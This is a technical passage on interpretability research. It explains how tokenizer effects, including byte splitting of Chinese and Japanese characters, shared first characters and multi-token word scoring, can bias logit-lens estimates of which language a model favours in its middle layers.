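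### Unequal numbers of matching tokens

Neither repair makes the sets the same size. In the original example, English has eight tokens and Chinese has two. If all ten had the same score, English would be four times as probable as Chinese, and each Chinese token would need to score ln 4 ≈ 1.4 points more than each English one to make the languages equally probable. The actual advantage is likely to be smaller, because "f" probably scores well below "_flower" when the hidden state represents a flower.

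Adding synonyms can widen the difference, because a dictionary that covers English more thoroughly than Estonian will supply more English words, each with its own starting tokens. Dumas and colleagues found that BabelNet has no definition for some concepts in some languages, so its coverage is uneven in at least that respect. The imbalance matters more when a researcher compares the English set with the Chinese set at the same layer than it does in Dumas and colleagues' experiments, which mainly measure how the probability of one set changes after they alter the hidden state.

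Counting fewer tokens can limit the imbalance. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), which compares how models represent different languages and kinds of data, uses the more probable of a word's forms with and without a leading space instead of adding their probabilities. The form with the space is usually more probable, but in arithmetic such as "a=b+c" the plain "c" is more probable after the plus sign. Taking the larger value prevents a word from scoring higher just because it has two entries. However, a word whose two forms each have a probability of 0.2 scores only 0.2, although its total probability is 0.4.

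Using only whole-word tokens would correct both layers of the invented example, but it would again limit the test to the small and unusual word lists of the single-token test. Summing over Start(w) avoids that restriction, and Bayazit and colleagues still used it in September 2026. As a control for the size of the sets, a researcher could also sum the probabilities of the starting tokens of unrelated words, such as "book" and 书, for each prompt about flowers, and check whether the English sets receive more probability than the Chinese ones when neither word is the answer.

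## Chinese and Japanese words split into characters and bytes

When Llama-2's tokenizer splits an English word, the first piece is often recognisable, as "_prepar" is. But it splits a Chinese or Japanese word that has no token of its own into characters, and any character without a token into the three bytes of its UTF-8 encoding. The logit lens may therefore show only one of six bytes at the start of a two-character word.

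This happens in the "préparation" example. The chart by Zhong and colleagues shows the start of the Chinese answer, 准备, as the byte token E5, the first byte of 准. The Japanese word, 準備, starts with a different character. How much E5 reveals depends on how UTF-8 encodes characters as bytes.

### From a character to three bytes

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point. In hexadecimal, the code point is U+51C6 for 准 and U+6E96 for 準. UTF-8 spreads the 16 binary digits of each of these code points over three bytes. The first byte starts with the fixed marker 1110, and the other two start with 10. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) notes that these markers take up 8 of the 24 binary digits in the three bytes.

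| | 准 | 準 |
|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+51C6 | U+6E96 |
| In binary, cut into 4, 6 and 6 digits | 0101 000111 000110 | 0110 111010 010110 |
| With the markers | 11100101 10000111 10000110 | 11100110 10111010 10010110 |
| The three bytes | E5 87 86 | E6 BA 96 |

The first byte, or lead byte, contains only the first hexadecimal digit of the code point, so it is E5 for 51C6 and E6 for 6E96. The other twelve binary digits can take 4,096 values, so E5 begins every character from U+5000 to U+5FFF. The main block of Chinese characters, U+4E00 to U+9FFF, has 20,992 code points and uses six lead bytes. E4 begins the first 512 code points, and E5 to E9 begin 4,096 each. Korean syllables use EA to ED, according to *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2025). Hiragana and katakana, the two syllabic scripts of Japanese (together called kana), use E3.

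A reading of E5 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese character comes next, and it rules out an English word. But it doesn't identify the character or the language, because thousands of characters start with that byte and Unicode usually gives a character the same code point in Chinese and Japanese. In Llama-2, E5 is also the first token of 哲学, which means "philosophy" in both languages.

准 and 準 have different lead bytes partly by luck. "Pencil" is 铅笔 in Chinese and 鉛筆 in Japanese. The first characters differ, but both start with the byte E9. Two characters drawn at random from the main block share a lead byte about 19% of the time.

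Some newer tokenizers lose less information at this step. Qwen's tokenizers build their whole vocabulary from bytes and can join the first two bytes of a character into one token. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often single-byte tokens occur in training text for Qwen3.8. In that estimate, the first bytes of three-byte characters make up only 4.3% of the non-English bytes. If every rare Chinese character became three single-byte tokens, first bytes would make up about a third of those tokens, so the tokenizer has probably joined them to the next byte in most cases.

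The first two bytes of a character narrow it to 64 possibilities, compared with 4,096 for the first byte alone. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), a method for keeping a model's output in the right language, uses this to classify incomplete characters. It fills in the lowest and highest possible last byte and checks which language blocks the resulting range overlaps. For E5 87, the range is U+51C0 to U+51FF, which lies entirely within the main Chinese block. But that range includes 出 ("go out"), which is common in both Chinese and Japanese, so the method can recognise the script but not whether the text is Chinese or Japanese.

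### How often Llama-2 falls back on bytes

*Ziya2* (2023), which describes a Chinese model built from Llama-2, counts just over 600 Chinese tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary, slightly fewer than Cui and Yao did. Japanese text also uses these tokens.

The effect on ordinary text is large. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) ran three tokenizers on the same 1,997 news sentences in 15 languages. One was the original LLaMA tokenizer, which Llama-2 also uses.

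| Tokenizer | English: tokens per sentence | Chinese: tokens per sentence | Chinese: share of byte tokens | Japanese: tokens per sentence | Japanese: share of byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 30.5 | 61.4 | 48% | 67.4 | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 48.1 | 20% | 62.3 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6 | 27.2 | not reported | 38.4 | not reported |

Moon and colleagues found almost the same shares for Llama-2's tokenizer on different text: 48.8% for Chinese and 23.4% for Japanese.

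The share of characters without a token is smaller than the share of byte tokens, because each such character produces three byte tokens. An average Chinese sentence has about 29 byte tokens, which spell about 10 characters, and 32 other tokens. If each of the other tokens is one character, the sentence has 42 characters, and about 24% of them have no token. The same calculation for Japanese gives about 10% of 56 characters. Mistral's figures imply the same sentence lengths, so the one-character assumption seems reasonable.

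The 10% figure probably understates the problem for Japanese test words. Ordinary Japanese text contains a lot of kana, which a small set of tokens can cover completely, but a word list made mostly of nouns contains far more Chinese characters.

### Lost and misplaced probability

Byte splitting can raise or lower the measured probability of a language. If 准 has no token, a study that counts only whole characters misses 准备 entirely, which lowers the probability of Chinese. First-token matching counts all the probability on E5, the first byte of 准, including any that belongs to other characters starting with the same byte, which raises the probability of Chinese.

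Even when E5 counts as Chinese, the measured probability of Chinese may be too low, especially in the middle layers. During training, the row for E5 in the unembedding matrix moved towards the hidden states that came before thousands of unrelated characters, so it probably represents something like "a character from this range comes next" rather than any particular meaning. The row for "_prepar" had a much narrower set of contexts, nearly all of them about preparing. A hidden state that represents preparation, but not yet its spelling, would then give "_prepar" a higher logit than E5, even if it had no other bias towards English.

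Cui and colleagues raised a related concern when they extended LLaMA's vocabulary. They argued that a model has difficulty learning what a Chinese character means from byte tokens, because those tokens also spell characters in other languages. Too little training may not be the reason, since Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3.8 and three other models, the rows for all bytes that can occur in valid text have lengths typical of trained tokens. They suggest that Qwen3.8 has seen these bytes often, but almost always as fragments of rare characters. Neither group measured how this affects the logit lens, so the size of the effect in the middle layers is unknown.

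### Words that share their first character

Giving every character its own token would not make Chinese and Japanese words distinguishable. "Music" is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese. The second characters differ because China and Japan simplified 樂 in different ways, but both words begin with 音, so they would share a first token.

Suppose the lens gives "_music" a probability of 0.35 and 音 a probability of 0.40. First-token matching then assigns 0.35 to English and 0.40 each to Chinese and Japanese, because it counts 音 once for each language. If the model would continue 音 with 乐 half the time and with 楽 the other half, the Chinese and Japanese words each have a probability of 0.20, so English should rank first.

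In this example the three language probabilities add up to 1.15, which is impossible for three different words. A total above 1 therefore always means double counting, but double counting can also occur when the total is below 1. If "_music" and 音 each had a probability of 0.2, the total would be 0.6, although 音 would still count twice.

The error always raises the measured probability, as it may have done for Japanese in Trinley and colleagues' English-to-Chinese results.

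### A stricter word filter

To avoid overlap between the two languages, Zhong and colleagues selected word pairs with the same meaning but different characters, using a database that compares Japanese vocabulary with Chinese. Yet their sample prompts include 音楽 and 音乐, which share their first character. The pair qualifies if "different" applies to the whole word, because the second characters differ. Their scores use all of a word's tokens, which limits the effect of the shared character, but reusing such a list with first-token matching would count 音 for both languages.

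A stricter filter would apply Wendler and colleagues' rule against shared starting tokens, including byte tokens, to each Chinese-Japanese pair. It would remove 音楽 and 音乐 for any tokenizer that has a token for 音. It would also remove 鉛筆 and 铅笔 if the tokenizer has no token for either first character, because both words would then start with the byte E9. As with single-token lists, the pairs would have to be checked separately for each tokenizer.

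Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a token belongs to only one language. 準備 and 准备 pass with lead bytes E6 and E5, but 準備 is also the standard traditional Chinese form, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Japanese also uses 准, for instance in 准教授 ("associate professor"). When 準備 appears in the middle layers of LLM-jp, a model trained largely on Japanese and English, it is far more likely to be Japanese. In a model trained on a lot of traditional Chinese, the same token would be ambiguous.

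The filter could therefore also require that a word's first character be used in only one of the languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applies this idea to closely related languages, with a logit-lens measure that counts only characters exclusive to one of them. "Musical instrument" would pass because its first character differs in Japanese (楽器), simplified Chinese (乐器) and traditional Chinese (樂器). The lead bytes of 楽 and 乐 also differ. Words usually written in kana in Japanese, such as りんご ("apple", 苹果 in Chinese), would also pass. But the list would be short, and it would over-represent words whose characters Japan and China simplified differently.

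### Reporting English against everything else

Another solution is to stop separating Chinese from Japanese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compares Qwen-3-8B with two models derived from it: Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, which was trained further on Japanese text, and CAT-Thinking, which was built on Swallow and trained with reinforcement learning to write its reasoning in Japanese. The study applies the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning and measures whether the top five tokens at each layer lean towards English or non-English.

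On English science questions, the curves for Swallow and CAT-Thinking are similar until the last few layers, where Swallow shifts to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. Over the last six layers, CAT-Thinking's average preference for non-English tokens is 0.34 to 0.57 higher than Swallow's, depending on the test set.

This measure counts 音 only once, so shared characters can't inflate the total. But it doesn't register a shift from Chinese to Japanese, and such a shift may have occurred. In the study's manual inspection of the tokens, CAT-Thinking's seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while those of the other two models included many Chinese ones. The paper says that it can't establish this quantitatively, yet its appendix labels the curves "Japanese-token preference", a stronger claim than the measure can support.

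The same study uses an easier test for finished reasoning, counting a text as Japanese if it contains at least one hiragana character. This works for whole passages because most Japanese grammatical words and endings are written in hiragana, but it fails for a single word such as 音楽, which contains no hiragana.

The paper recommends that researchers either report English against non-English or give bounds. It doesn't work out the bounds, but they are simple to calculate. Suppose the lens gives these probabilities at one layer:

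| Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| English | 0.42 |
| Only in Japanese (such as kana and 楽) | 0.10 |
| Only in Chinese (such as 乐) | 0.15 |
| In both (such as 音 and the byte E5) | 0.30 |
| Other | 0.03 |

Japanese has at least 0.10, and at most 0.40 if all the shared tokens belong to it. Chinese has between 0.15 and 0.45. English is ahead of Japanese whichever language the shared tokens belong to, but it may not be ahead of Chinese. Unlike the English/non-English split, these bounds allow a comparison between Chinese and Japanese, and they show where the data are insufficient to decide it.

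Bytes are also a problem for languages whose script no other major language uses. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for Latin-letter spellings in the middle layers of models writing Hindi, Telugu, Chinese and other languages. They warn that tokenizers that split characters into several bytes complicate logit-lens analysis, and they recommend repeating the work on models with other tokenizers. The warning applies especially to Telugu, for which Kannekanti and colleagues found that 90% of the tokens from LLaMA's tokenizer are bytes.

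### What a larger vocabulary fixes

Kim and Jung counted the distinct characters that have their own token in several newer vocabularies. The Llama-2 row uses counts from *Ziya2* and from Cui and Yao.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Chinese characters | Kana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 32,000 | about 600 to 700 | not reported |
| Tekken (Mistral NeMo) | 131,072 | 1,599 | 156 |
| o200k_base (GPT-4o) | 200,019 | 2,527 | 153 |
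| Qwen 2.5 | 151,665 | 8,804 | 180 |

Qwen 2.5 has a smaller vocabulary than GPT-4o but more than three times as many Chinese characters, so vocabulary size alone doesn't determine coverage. Zhang and colleagues report that with the tokenizer of the newer Qwen3.8, bytes from split characters make up only 0.44% of the tokens in Chinese web text and 0.29% in Japanese. In Chinese, most of these bytes come from rare characters such as 谥 ("posthumous title"). For a list of everyday words, byte splitting should cause almost no error in such a model, whether from lost probability or from probability added by a shared lead byte.

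Errors from shared characters shrink only when whole words get their own tokens. Adding more characters to the vocabulary doesn't help, because 音 begins both the Chinese and Japanese words for "music". Qwen2.5 needs 27.2 tokens for a Chinese sentence of about 42 characters, so many of its tokens must span more than one character. If Chinese 音乐 and Japanese 音楽 each have a token, the lens can give each word its own probability. If only 音乐 has one, the lens again compares a whole word with the first piece of another. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as 哲学, remain ambiguous with any vocabulary.

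Even a large vocabulary may lack entries for everyday words. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that Llama 3's vocabulary includes 在线观看 ("watch online") and the name of a casino, presumably because both appeared often in the web text used to build it.

A change of vocabulary also complicates comparisons between models. Zhong and colleagues compare Llama-2 with the first Swallow model, which is Llama-2 trained further on Japanese. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) reports that Swallow's developers also added 11,176 Japanese entries to the vocabulary and initialized each entry's row as the average of the rows for the pieces Llama-2 had used for the same text. If Swallow gives Japanese a higher probability than Llama-2 does, the cause could be the Japanese training text, the new tokens or both.

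## Scoring words made of several tokens

First-token matching counts 音 for both Chinese and Japanese because it ignores how the word continues. Product scoring takes a lens reading for every token in the word and multiplies the results. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) adopted this method to study Japanese models in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*. They wanted to test two-character words because a single Chinese or Japanese character often has no clear meaning of its own, but Llama-2's tokenizer splits nearly all such words.

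### One reading per token

Suppose the tokenizer cuts a word into the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. To score the word at layer i:

1. Apply the logit lens at layer i at the end of the prompt, and record p₁, the probability of x₁.
2. Add x₁ to the prompt, even if the lens favoured a different token. Run the model again and record p₂, the probability of x₂ at the same layer.
3. Continue to the last token and multiply the results: P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

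In this invented example, the English answer is the single token "library", and the tokenizer splits the Japanese answer, 図書館, into three single-character tokens.

| Token scored | Already supplied | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| _library | nothing | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 図 | nothing | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 書 | 図 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 館 | 図書 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **English score** | | **0.50** | **0.02** |
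| **Japanese score** | | **0.14** | **0.86** |

First-token matching would give Japanese a score of 0.20 at the middle layer. The product of the token probabilities is lower because it excludes other words that begin with 図, such as 図形 ("figure").

The hidden state at layer i depends only on the first i layers, which form a smaller language model when combined with the unembedding step. The product is the probability that this smaller model generates the word with these particular tokens. The scores of different words therefore can't add up to more than 1, unless one word is the beginning of another. In the earlier example with "music", 音乐 and 音楽 would score 0.20 each instead of 0.40.

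However, the method counts only one way of splitting the word into tokens. If a study scores "_library" but the model would write "library" directly after the quotation mark, without a space, the score leaves out the probability of "library".

### How extra tokens change the score

No token's probability can be greater than 1, so multiplying by an extra token's probability can only lower a word's score or leave it unchanged. Suppose a layer gives "_library" and 図 a probability of 0.40 each, and each later character in 図書館 0.70. The Japanese word then scores 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.20, half the score of the English word. Byte tokens make the loss larger. A two-character word takes six tokens if neither character has its own token, and six factors of 0.90 multiply to 0.53.

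If the model assigned the missing probability to 図形, the product correctly excludes it from the score for 図書館. But 図形 is also Japanese, so the score for the word understates the probability of Japanese.

If the missing probability went to English tokens, the same preference for English counts against Japanese several times. Suppose a layer gives English tokens 0.60 and the correct Japanese token 0.30 at each of three steps. English leads by two to one at each step, but multiplying the three Japanese probabilities gives a final score of 0.027, compared with 0.60 for English, a ratio of about 22 to one.

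This can happen in Llama-2-13B. In an example from Saji and colleagues, the model translates the French word for "door" into Arabic *bab*, which it writes one letter at a time. After the first Arabic letter, the most likely token in layers 20 to about 32 is still an English word such as "_gates" or "_doors". Multiplying the readings for the Arabic letters would give a score close to zero in those layers, much smaller than the first reading alone.

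Supplying the correct tokens has the opposite effect. No English word begins with 図, so once that character is in the prompt, it rules out "library". In the table, the later factors are 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.20 for the first. If both languages remained possible at every step, with the same odds each time, Japanese would score 0.008 instead of 0.14. Two of the three factors mostly measure how well the layer can finish a word whose beginning is already in the prompt, so the higher score doesn't mean that the layer leans more towards Japanese.

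Reporting p₁ next to the product would show how much of a low score comes from the first step. Alternatively, comparing three-token Japanese words with three-token English words would give both scores the same number of factors.

### Correcting for length

A common remedy for the penalty on long words is to average over the tokens. In practice, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the nth root of the product:

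normalised score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For 図書館 at the middle layer, this gives the cube root of 0.144, or 0.52. The English word has only one token, so its score stays at 0.50. Japanese is now slightly ahead, although "library" was two and a half times as probable as 図 as the first token. This happens because the average gives the two easy later steps as much weight as the first. The two scores also add up to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of two alternative words.

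Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found the same problem in English grammar. They tested whether small models (14 million to 410 million parameters) prefer the correct verb form after a singular or plural subject. For some verbs, the plural form ("admire") is one token and the singular ("admires") is two. With the sum of log-probabilities, the models gradually learned to prefer the correct form. With the average, the two-token form always scored higher after the early stages of training, even when the subject was plural. They concluded that averaging corrects too strongly. These scores came from the final layer, but the arithmetic is the same in a middle layer.

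Dividing the log-probability by the number of bytes keeps the score from depending on how the tokenizer splits a word, but makes it depend on the script. "Flower" takes six bytes and 花 takes three. If both have a probability of 0.25, which is two bits of surprise, the surprise per byte is a third of a bit for "flower" and two thirds of a bit for 花. Bayazit and colleagues, who use a per-byte score to compare how well models handle many languages, warn that it remains sensitive to script for this reason.

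The raw product therefore favours words with few tokens, and the average tends to favour words with many. Zhong and colleagues use the raw product, so their method is more likely to overstate English's lead in a model that splits Japanese words into many tokens.

### Nine models, 166 words

For the larger study, Zhong and colleagues assembled 166 sets of words with the same meaning. They started from Japanese-Chinese pairs and had GPT-4 translate the Japanese words into the other languages. For the cloze task, GPT-4 also wrote a short description of each word in each language, and the model being tested had to supply the missing word. GPT-4 described "music", for example, as the art of sound that can be heard. The prompts contained as many solved examples as Wendler and colleagues' prompts.

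The study compares Llama 2 with two kinds of model for each of four languages. One kind is an English-centred model trained further on another language, and the other is trained on a mixture of languages from the start.

| Model | Training | English | Specialised language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | from scratch | 89.7% | 0.1% Japanese | 10.2% |
| Swallow | continued from Llama 2 | 10% | 90% Japanese | 0% |
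| LLM-jp-3 | from scratch | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | 7.4% |
| ChineseLLaMA2 | continued from Llama 2 | 0% | 100% Chinese | 0% |
| Baichuan2 | from scratch | undisclosed | undisclosed (Chinese) | undisclosed |
| Claire-Mistral | continued from Mistral | 0% | 100% French | 0% |
| Lucie | from scratch | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 34.6% |
| SambaLingo-Arabic | continued from Llama 2 | 25% | 75% Arabic | 0% |
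| Jais | from scratch | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 11.6% |

The published shares for LLM-jp-3 add up to slightly more than 100%. In the study, "balanced" refers to the models trained from scratch on two main languages, although Jais's training data had twice as much English as Arabic.

For the continued models, the language shares cover only the added training, so they understate the proportion of English in the models' full training text. According to the 2024 study, Llama 2 was trained on 2,000 billion tokens and Swallow on another 100 billion. Over both stages, Swallow's training text was therefore about 86% English and 4% Japanese.

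On the cloze task, Llama 2's readout was English for all four languages. In the continued models, the specialised language appeared in the early layers, but English was usually stronger in the middle ones. The balanced models mostly favoured their own language from the early layers on and gave English little probability.

The translation task used English, French, Chinese and Japanese as both source and target. In Swallow and LLM-jp-3, Japanese became more probable in the later middle layers when the target was Japanese or Chinese, and in earlier layers when the source was Japanese or Chinese. Swallow mixed English and Japanese, while LLM-jp-3 tended to favour one at a time. In some LLM-jp-3 translations, probability peaked first for a language close to the source, then for one close to the target, and finally for the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern a "Probabilistic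 Cascade" and also found it in Baichuan2.

### How far the token count could explain the results

The length penalty affects these comparisons unequally. A two-character Japanese word takes at least two tokens in Llama 2, and up to six if both characters must be encoded as bytes. In Swallow and LLM-jp-3, 準備 ("preparation") is a single token. Llama 2's low Japanese scores could therefore come partly from multiplying more token probabilities. The word list may add to the problem, because it favours words with characters that Japanese and Chinese write differently, and Llama 2's small set of characters probably lacks many of these.

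Comparisons within one model are stronger evidence. When LLM-jp-3 translates into Chinese instead of French, the study scores the same Japanese words, split into the same tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain why Japanese becomes more probable. The result shows that the readout depends on the source and target languages, but not whether English or Japanese would be more probable if their words had equal numbers of tokens.

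In the 2024 study, Swallow's translations between French and Chinese were an exception to this pattern, because Japanese was more probable when the target was French than when it was Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suggest that French-Chinese word pairs in Swallow's training text may be responsible, but say this is hard to verify. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, reported the expected pattern for translations from English. They also used a list of 166 words from the same database, very likely the same list, so their result does not independently confirm the pattern.

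Product scoring also can't correct errors in the word list. When English and French share a word, multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens gives the same score for both languages. Such shared words may have raised Lucie's score for English. Zhong and colleagues could not check GPT-4's Arabic translations and suggest that unusual word choices may explain the low Arabic scores. Another possible cause is that the Arabic words have more tokens than the English ones.

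One experiment in the 2024 study avoids products by using 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms that are all single tokens in Swallow. The researchers subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, where English usually led, from the one at layer 40, and averaged the difference over the 30 pairs. When they added this average to a layer-26 state, the top tokens changed from English to Japanese. The same shift worked for words with different meanings, which suggests that part of the hidden state represents the output language separately from the concept. The unshifted state could still be neutral between the two languages, as in the earlier "sweet" example.

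The studies also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, and these show why a language probability needs a fixed meaning. When Llama 2 was asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts, its middle layers first gave "_September", the usual American answer, and then "_April", the correct one. Both are English tokens. The larger study used 49 such questions to compare an English answer about the United States with a Japanese answer about Japan. A low score for the Japanese answer could therefore mean that the layer favoured English, the American answer, or both.

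### Latin letters that are not English

Saji and colleagues examined the later tokens of a word separately instead of multiplying their probabilities. They were looking for romanised words, which are words from another script spelled in Latin letters, such as *rassi*, the Hindi word for "rope". If "rass" appears in a middle layer while the model is writing Hindi, the lens shows a Latin-letter token that isn't English.

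Their method changes the set of matching tokens at each step:

- **First token of the word:** any beginning of the romanised word, with or without a leading space, such as "r", "ras" or "_rassi".
- **Middle tokens:** any part of it, such as "ass".
- **Last token:** any ending, such as "si" or "i".

A step counts as romanised if one of these tokens has a probability above 0.1. The researchers also tried thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01, and chose 0.1 as the best balance between false matches and missed ones. They discarded words whose romanised tokens overlapped with those of the English word or the word in its own script. For each of the last ten layers, they calculated the share of steps that counted as romanised.

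When an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B translated from English, the share was between 0 and 0.01 at the first token for most languages, but between 0 and 0.2 at the last. A larger match set can't explain the increase, because a five-letter word such as *rassi* has ten possible matches at the first step and only five at the last. Short endings such as "i" could still match by accident, which a researcher could check by counting the endings of unrelated words.

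Saji and colleagues think that the first token involves a harder decision, while by the last token the model has already selected the word and only has to produce it in the right script. Whatever the cause, a test that uses only the first token misses most of this effect. Product scoring includes the later tokens but measures only the probability of the correct Hindi token, so probability on "si" lowers the Hindi score without counting towards any language.

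A study that treated all Latin letters as English would make the opposite mistake. When Llama-2-13B translated "flower" into romanised Malayalam, its middle layers showed "push", which looks like an English verb but is the beginning of *pushpam*, a Malayalam word for "flower". Joining tokens into whole words before identifying their language, as *LinguaMap* (2026) does for the text a model generates, would help with some of these cases. But the tokens at a middle layer need not form a word. In one late layer of the Arabic example, the top tokens at successive steps were "_door", "_door", "ab" and "_doors", so the second and third would form "doorab".

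Saji and colleagues found romanised tokens in six of the seven languages they measured. They attribute the exception, Chinese, to its writing system and the large amount of Chinese text available for training. The tokenizer may be another reason. Most of the Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues counted were single tokens in Gemma-2-27B, a larger model of the same family, and a single-token word has no later step at which a romanised ending could appear.

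The study also compared translations into the usual script with translations into romanised text. In Gemma-2-9B, words in five Indian languages appeared from about layer 40 of 42 in their own script, and one or two layers earlier when romanised. English led through the middle layers in both cases. Scripts that split into many tokens therefore can't be the only reason for the English lead, although romanised Indian words are also rare in training text and usually take several tokens.

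### What decides the script

*The Latin Substrate* extends this work to transliteration, where the model keeps the word but changes its script. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in its later layers before the Devanagari letters did. These are pieces of *kaduva*, the Malayalam word in Latin letters, although neither the source nor the target used that alphabet. Romanised tokens appeared more often in this task than in the earlier study's translation, repetition and cloze tasks.

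The researchers then tested what controls the choice of script by changing the activity of attention heads, the components that pass information from one position in the text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the activity of five late-layer heads during romanised Hindi prompts with activity recorded on the same prompts in Devanagari. All 70 test outputs changed to Devanagari when they did this at every step, and 36% changed when they did it only for the first token. Replacing five random heads changed none.

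In these longer outputs, the model kept selecting its script as it wrote, so the first token doesn't always settle which script it uses. Within a single word, the supplied beginning probably constrains the script more, but the later token probabilities in a product may still measure some competition between scripts.

The default script also seems to be Latin. When the researchers switched off ten of the heads, 20% of the outputs that should have been in Devanagari changed to Latin letters, and none changed from Latin letters to Devanagari. Part of the apparent preference for English in the middle layers could therefore be a preference for the Latin alphabet. This can't explain whole English words such as "_gates", which are not romanised Arabic.

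### Split words inside the model

Product scoring treats a split word as a series of separate predictions, but a model may represent it as one unit. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this with English words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits. They took the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it alone, without the word's tokens, into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases. It failed to repeat 22.6% of the words regardless of which layer the state came from.

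*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies how a model combines the pieces of a word. It artificially splits ordinary single-token English words and compares the resulting states with those for the intact words. In Llama-2-7B, this combining begins mainly in the second layer, where attention brings in information about the earlier piece and the next part of the layer combines it with the last piece. It can fail depending on where the word is split. After "_ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. After "_advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

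*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models also represent a word's beginning before they represent the whole word, in languages from English to Gujarati. So the later factors in a product may depend on how well a model combines the pieces it has just received, as well as on the language it favours.

All these experiments concern words that the model has already read. The logit lens is normally applied before the model writes the answer, and a model that represents 図書館 in a single hidden state after reading it may not do so before writing it. Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce a split word in one step. They used the hidden states of split words to create new rows for the unembedding matrix, then briefly trained only those rows. In Arabic text, Llama-2-7B chose the correct new token 40.2% of the time, while the original model had predicted the first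 token of the same words 41.3% of the time. The method worked less well on English Wikipedia text, where the corresponding figures were 17.1% and 32.2%. The Arabic test included only words that occurred at least 50 times, while the English test also included words that occurred once.

Adding such rows for 図書館 and other split words would let a researcher compare whole words in both languages with a single reading, without multiplying or averaging. But the new rows would have their own bias, because Kaplan and colleagues convert hidden states into rows using a transformation fitted to the model's existing tokens, which in Llama-2 are mainly English and other Latin-script text. Their method also leaves out any word the model can't reassemble, so the least familiar Japanese words would still be missing.

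## Whether an English-heavy vocabulary makes English readouts likelier

A vocabulary of mostly English and other Latin-script tokens could produce an English readout even from a hidden state that favours no language. Words in other languages may lack tokens of their own, several English tokens may fit the same concept, and training may have adjusted the English rows of the unembedding matrix more thoroughly. These mechanisms would produce different results, so existing experiments can partly distinguish them.

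### Availability, multiplicity and exposure

Availability concerns words that have no token of their own. Suppose a middle layer represents a concept but not yet its spelling, and the English word for the concept has a token while the Russian word doesn't. The unembedding row for the English token can match the concept directly, but the row for the first piece of the Russian word matches it only loosely, because that piece also begins many unrelated words. The lens therefore gives an English readout, even if the state would have matched a whole-word Russian token equally well.

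Multiplicity is the number of tokens that fit a concept. If "flower", "Flower" and "flowers" all fit but only one Chinese token does, the English tokens can have a higher total probability even if none of them scores higher than the Chinese one. Multiplicity also affects studies that report only the top token. If the scores of eight English tokens and two Chinese ones are drawn at random from the same distribution, the top token is English 80% of the time.

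English tokens occurred far more often in Llama-2's training text, so their rows in the unembedding matrix received more training and may fit the model's concepts better. The English word can therefore score higher even when its translation is also a single token. This difference in exposure comes mainly from the training text, but the vocabulary contributes, because when a word is split, its occurrences train pieces that other words also use rather than a token of its own.

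A simplified formula shows how these effects combine. If m English tokens each have the score s_E and n Chinese tokens each have the score s_C, then

ln(P(English) / P(Chinese)) = (s_E − s_C) + ln(m / n).

Multiplicity is the last term. Availability lowers s_C by replacing a word's row with the row for a character or a byte, and exposure raises s_E. A hidden state that actually leans towards English also increases s_E − s_C, so we can't tell from a single reading what caused the increase.

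The table shows what should happen to the English lead if one mechanism were its only cause.

| Change to the test or the model | Availability | Multiplicity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only words that are one token in both languages | disappears | stays, if other English forms still count | stays |
| Count exactly one token per language | stays | disappears | stays |
| Give split words their own tokens, with the same training text | disappears | shrinks slightly | stays |
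| Train on more Chinese text, with the same vocabulary | stays | stays | shrinks |

### Copying words in Chinese and Estonian

The best evidence for availability comes from the repetition task, where the model only has to copy a word. With French, German and Russian words, English rises first, though its lead is smaller than in the other tasks. With Chinese words, Chinese rises at the same time as English or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be the reason, because all their Chinese words are single tokens, while many of the French, German and Russian words are split.

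The Estonian test doesn't fit this explanation. Nearly all the Estonian words are split into multiple tokens, so the explanation predicts an even clearer English lead than for Russian. Yet when Llama-2-7B copies Estonian words, Estonian overtakes English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese does. Chinese has the most single-token words and Estonian the fewest, but they behave alike, while the three languages in between show English first.

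First-token matching may explain part of the Estonian result. The first piece of the word is already in the prompt, so the model may be able to copy it without representing the whole word. Short pieces also begin many other words, which can inflate the Estonian total. But the same is true of French and German, where English still rises first.

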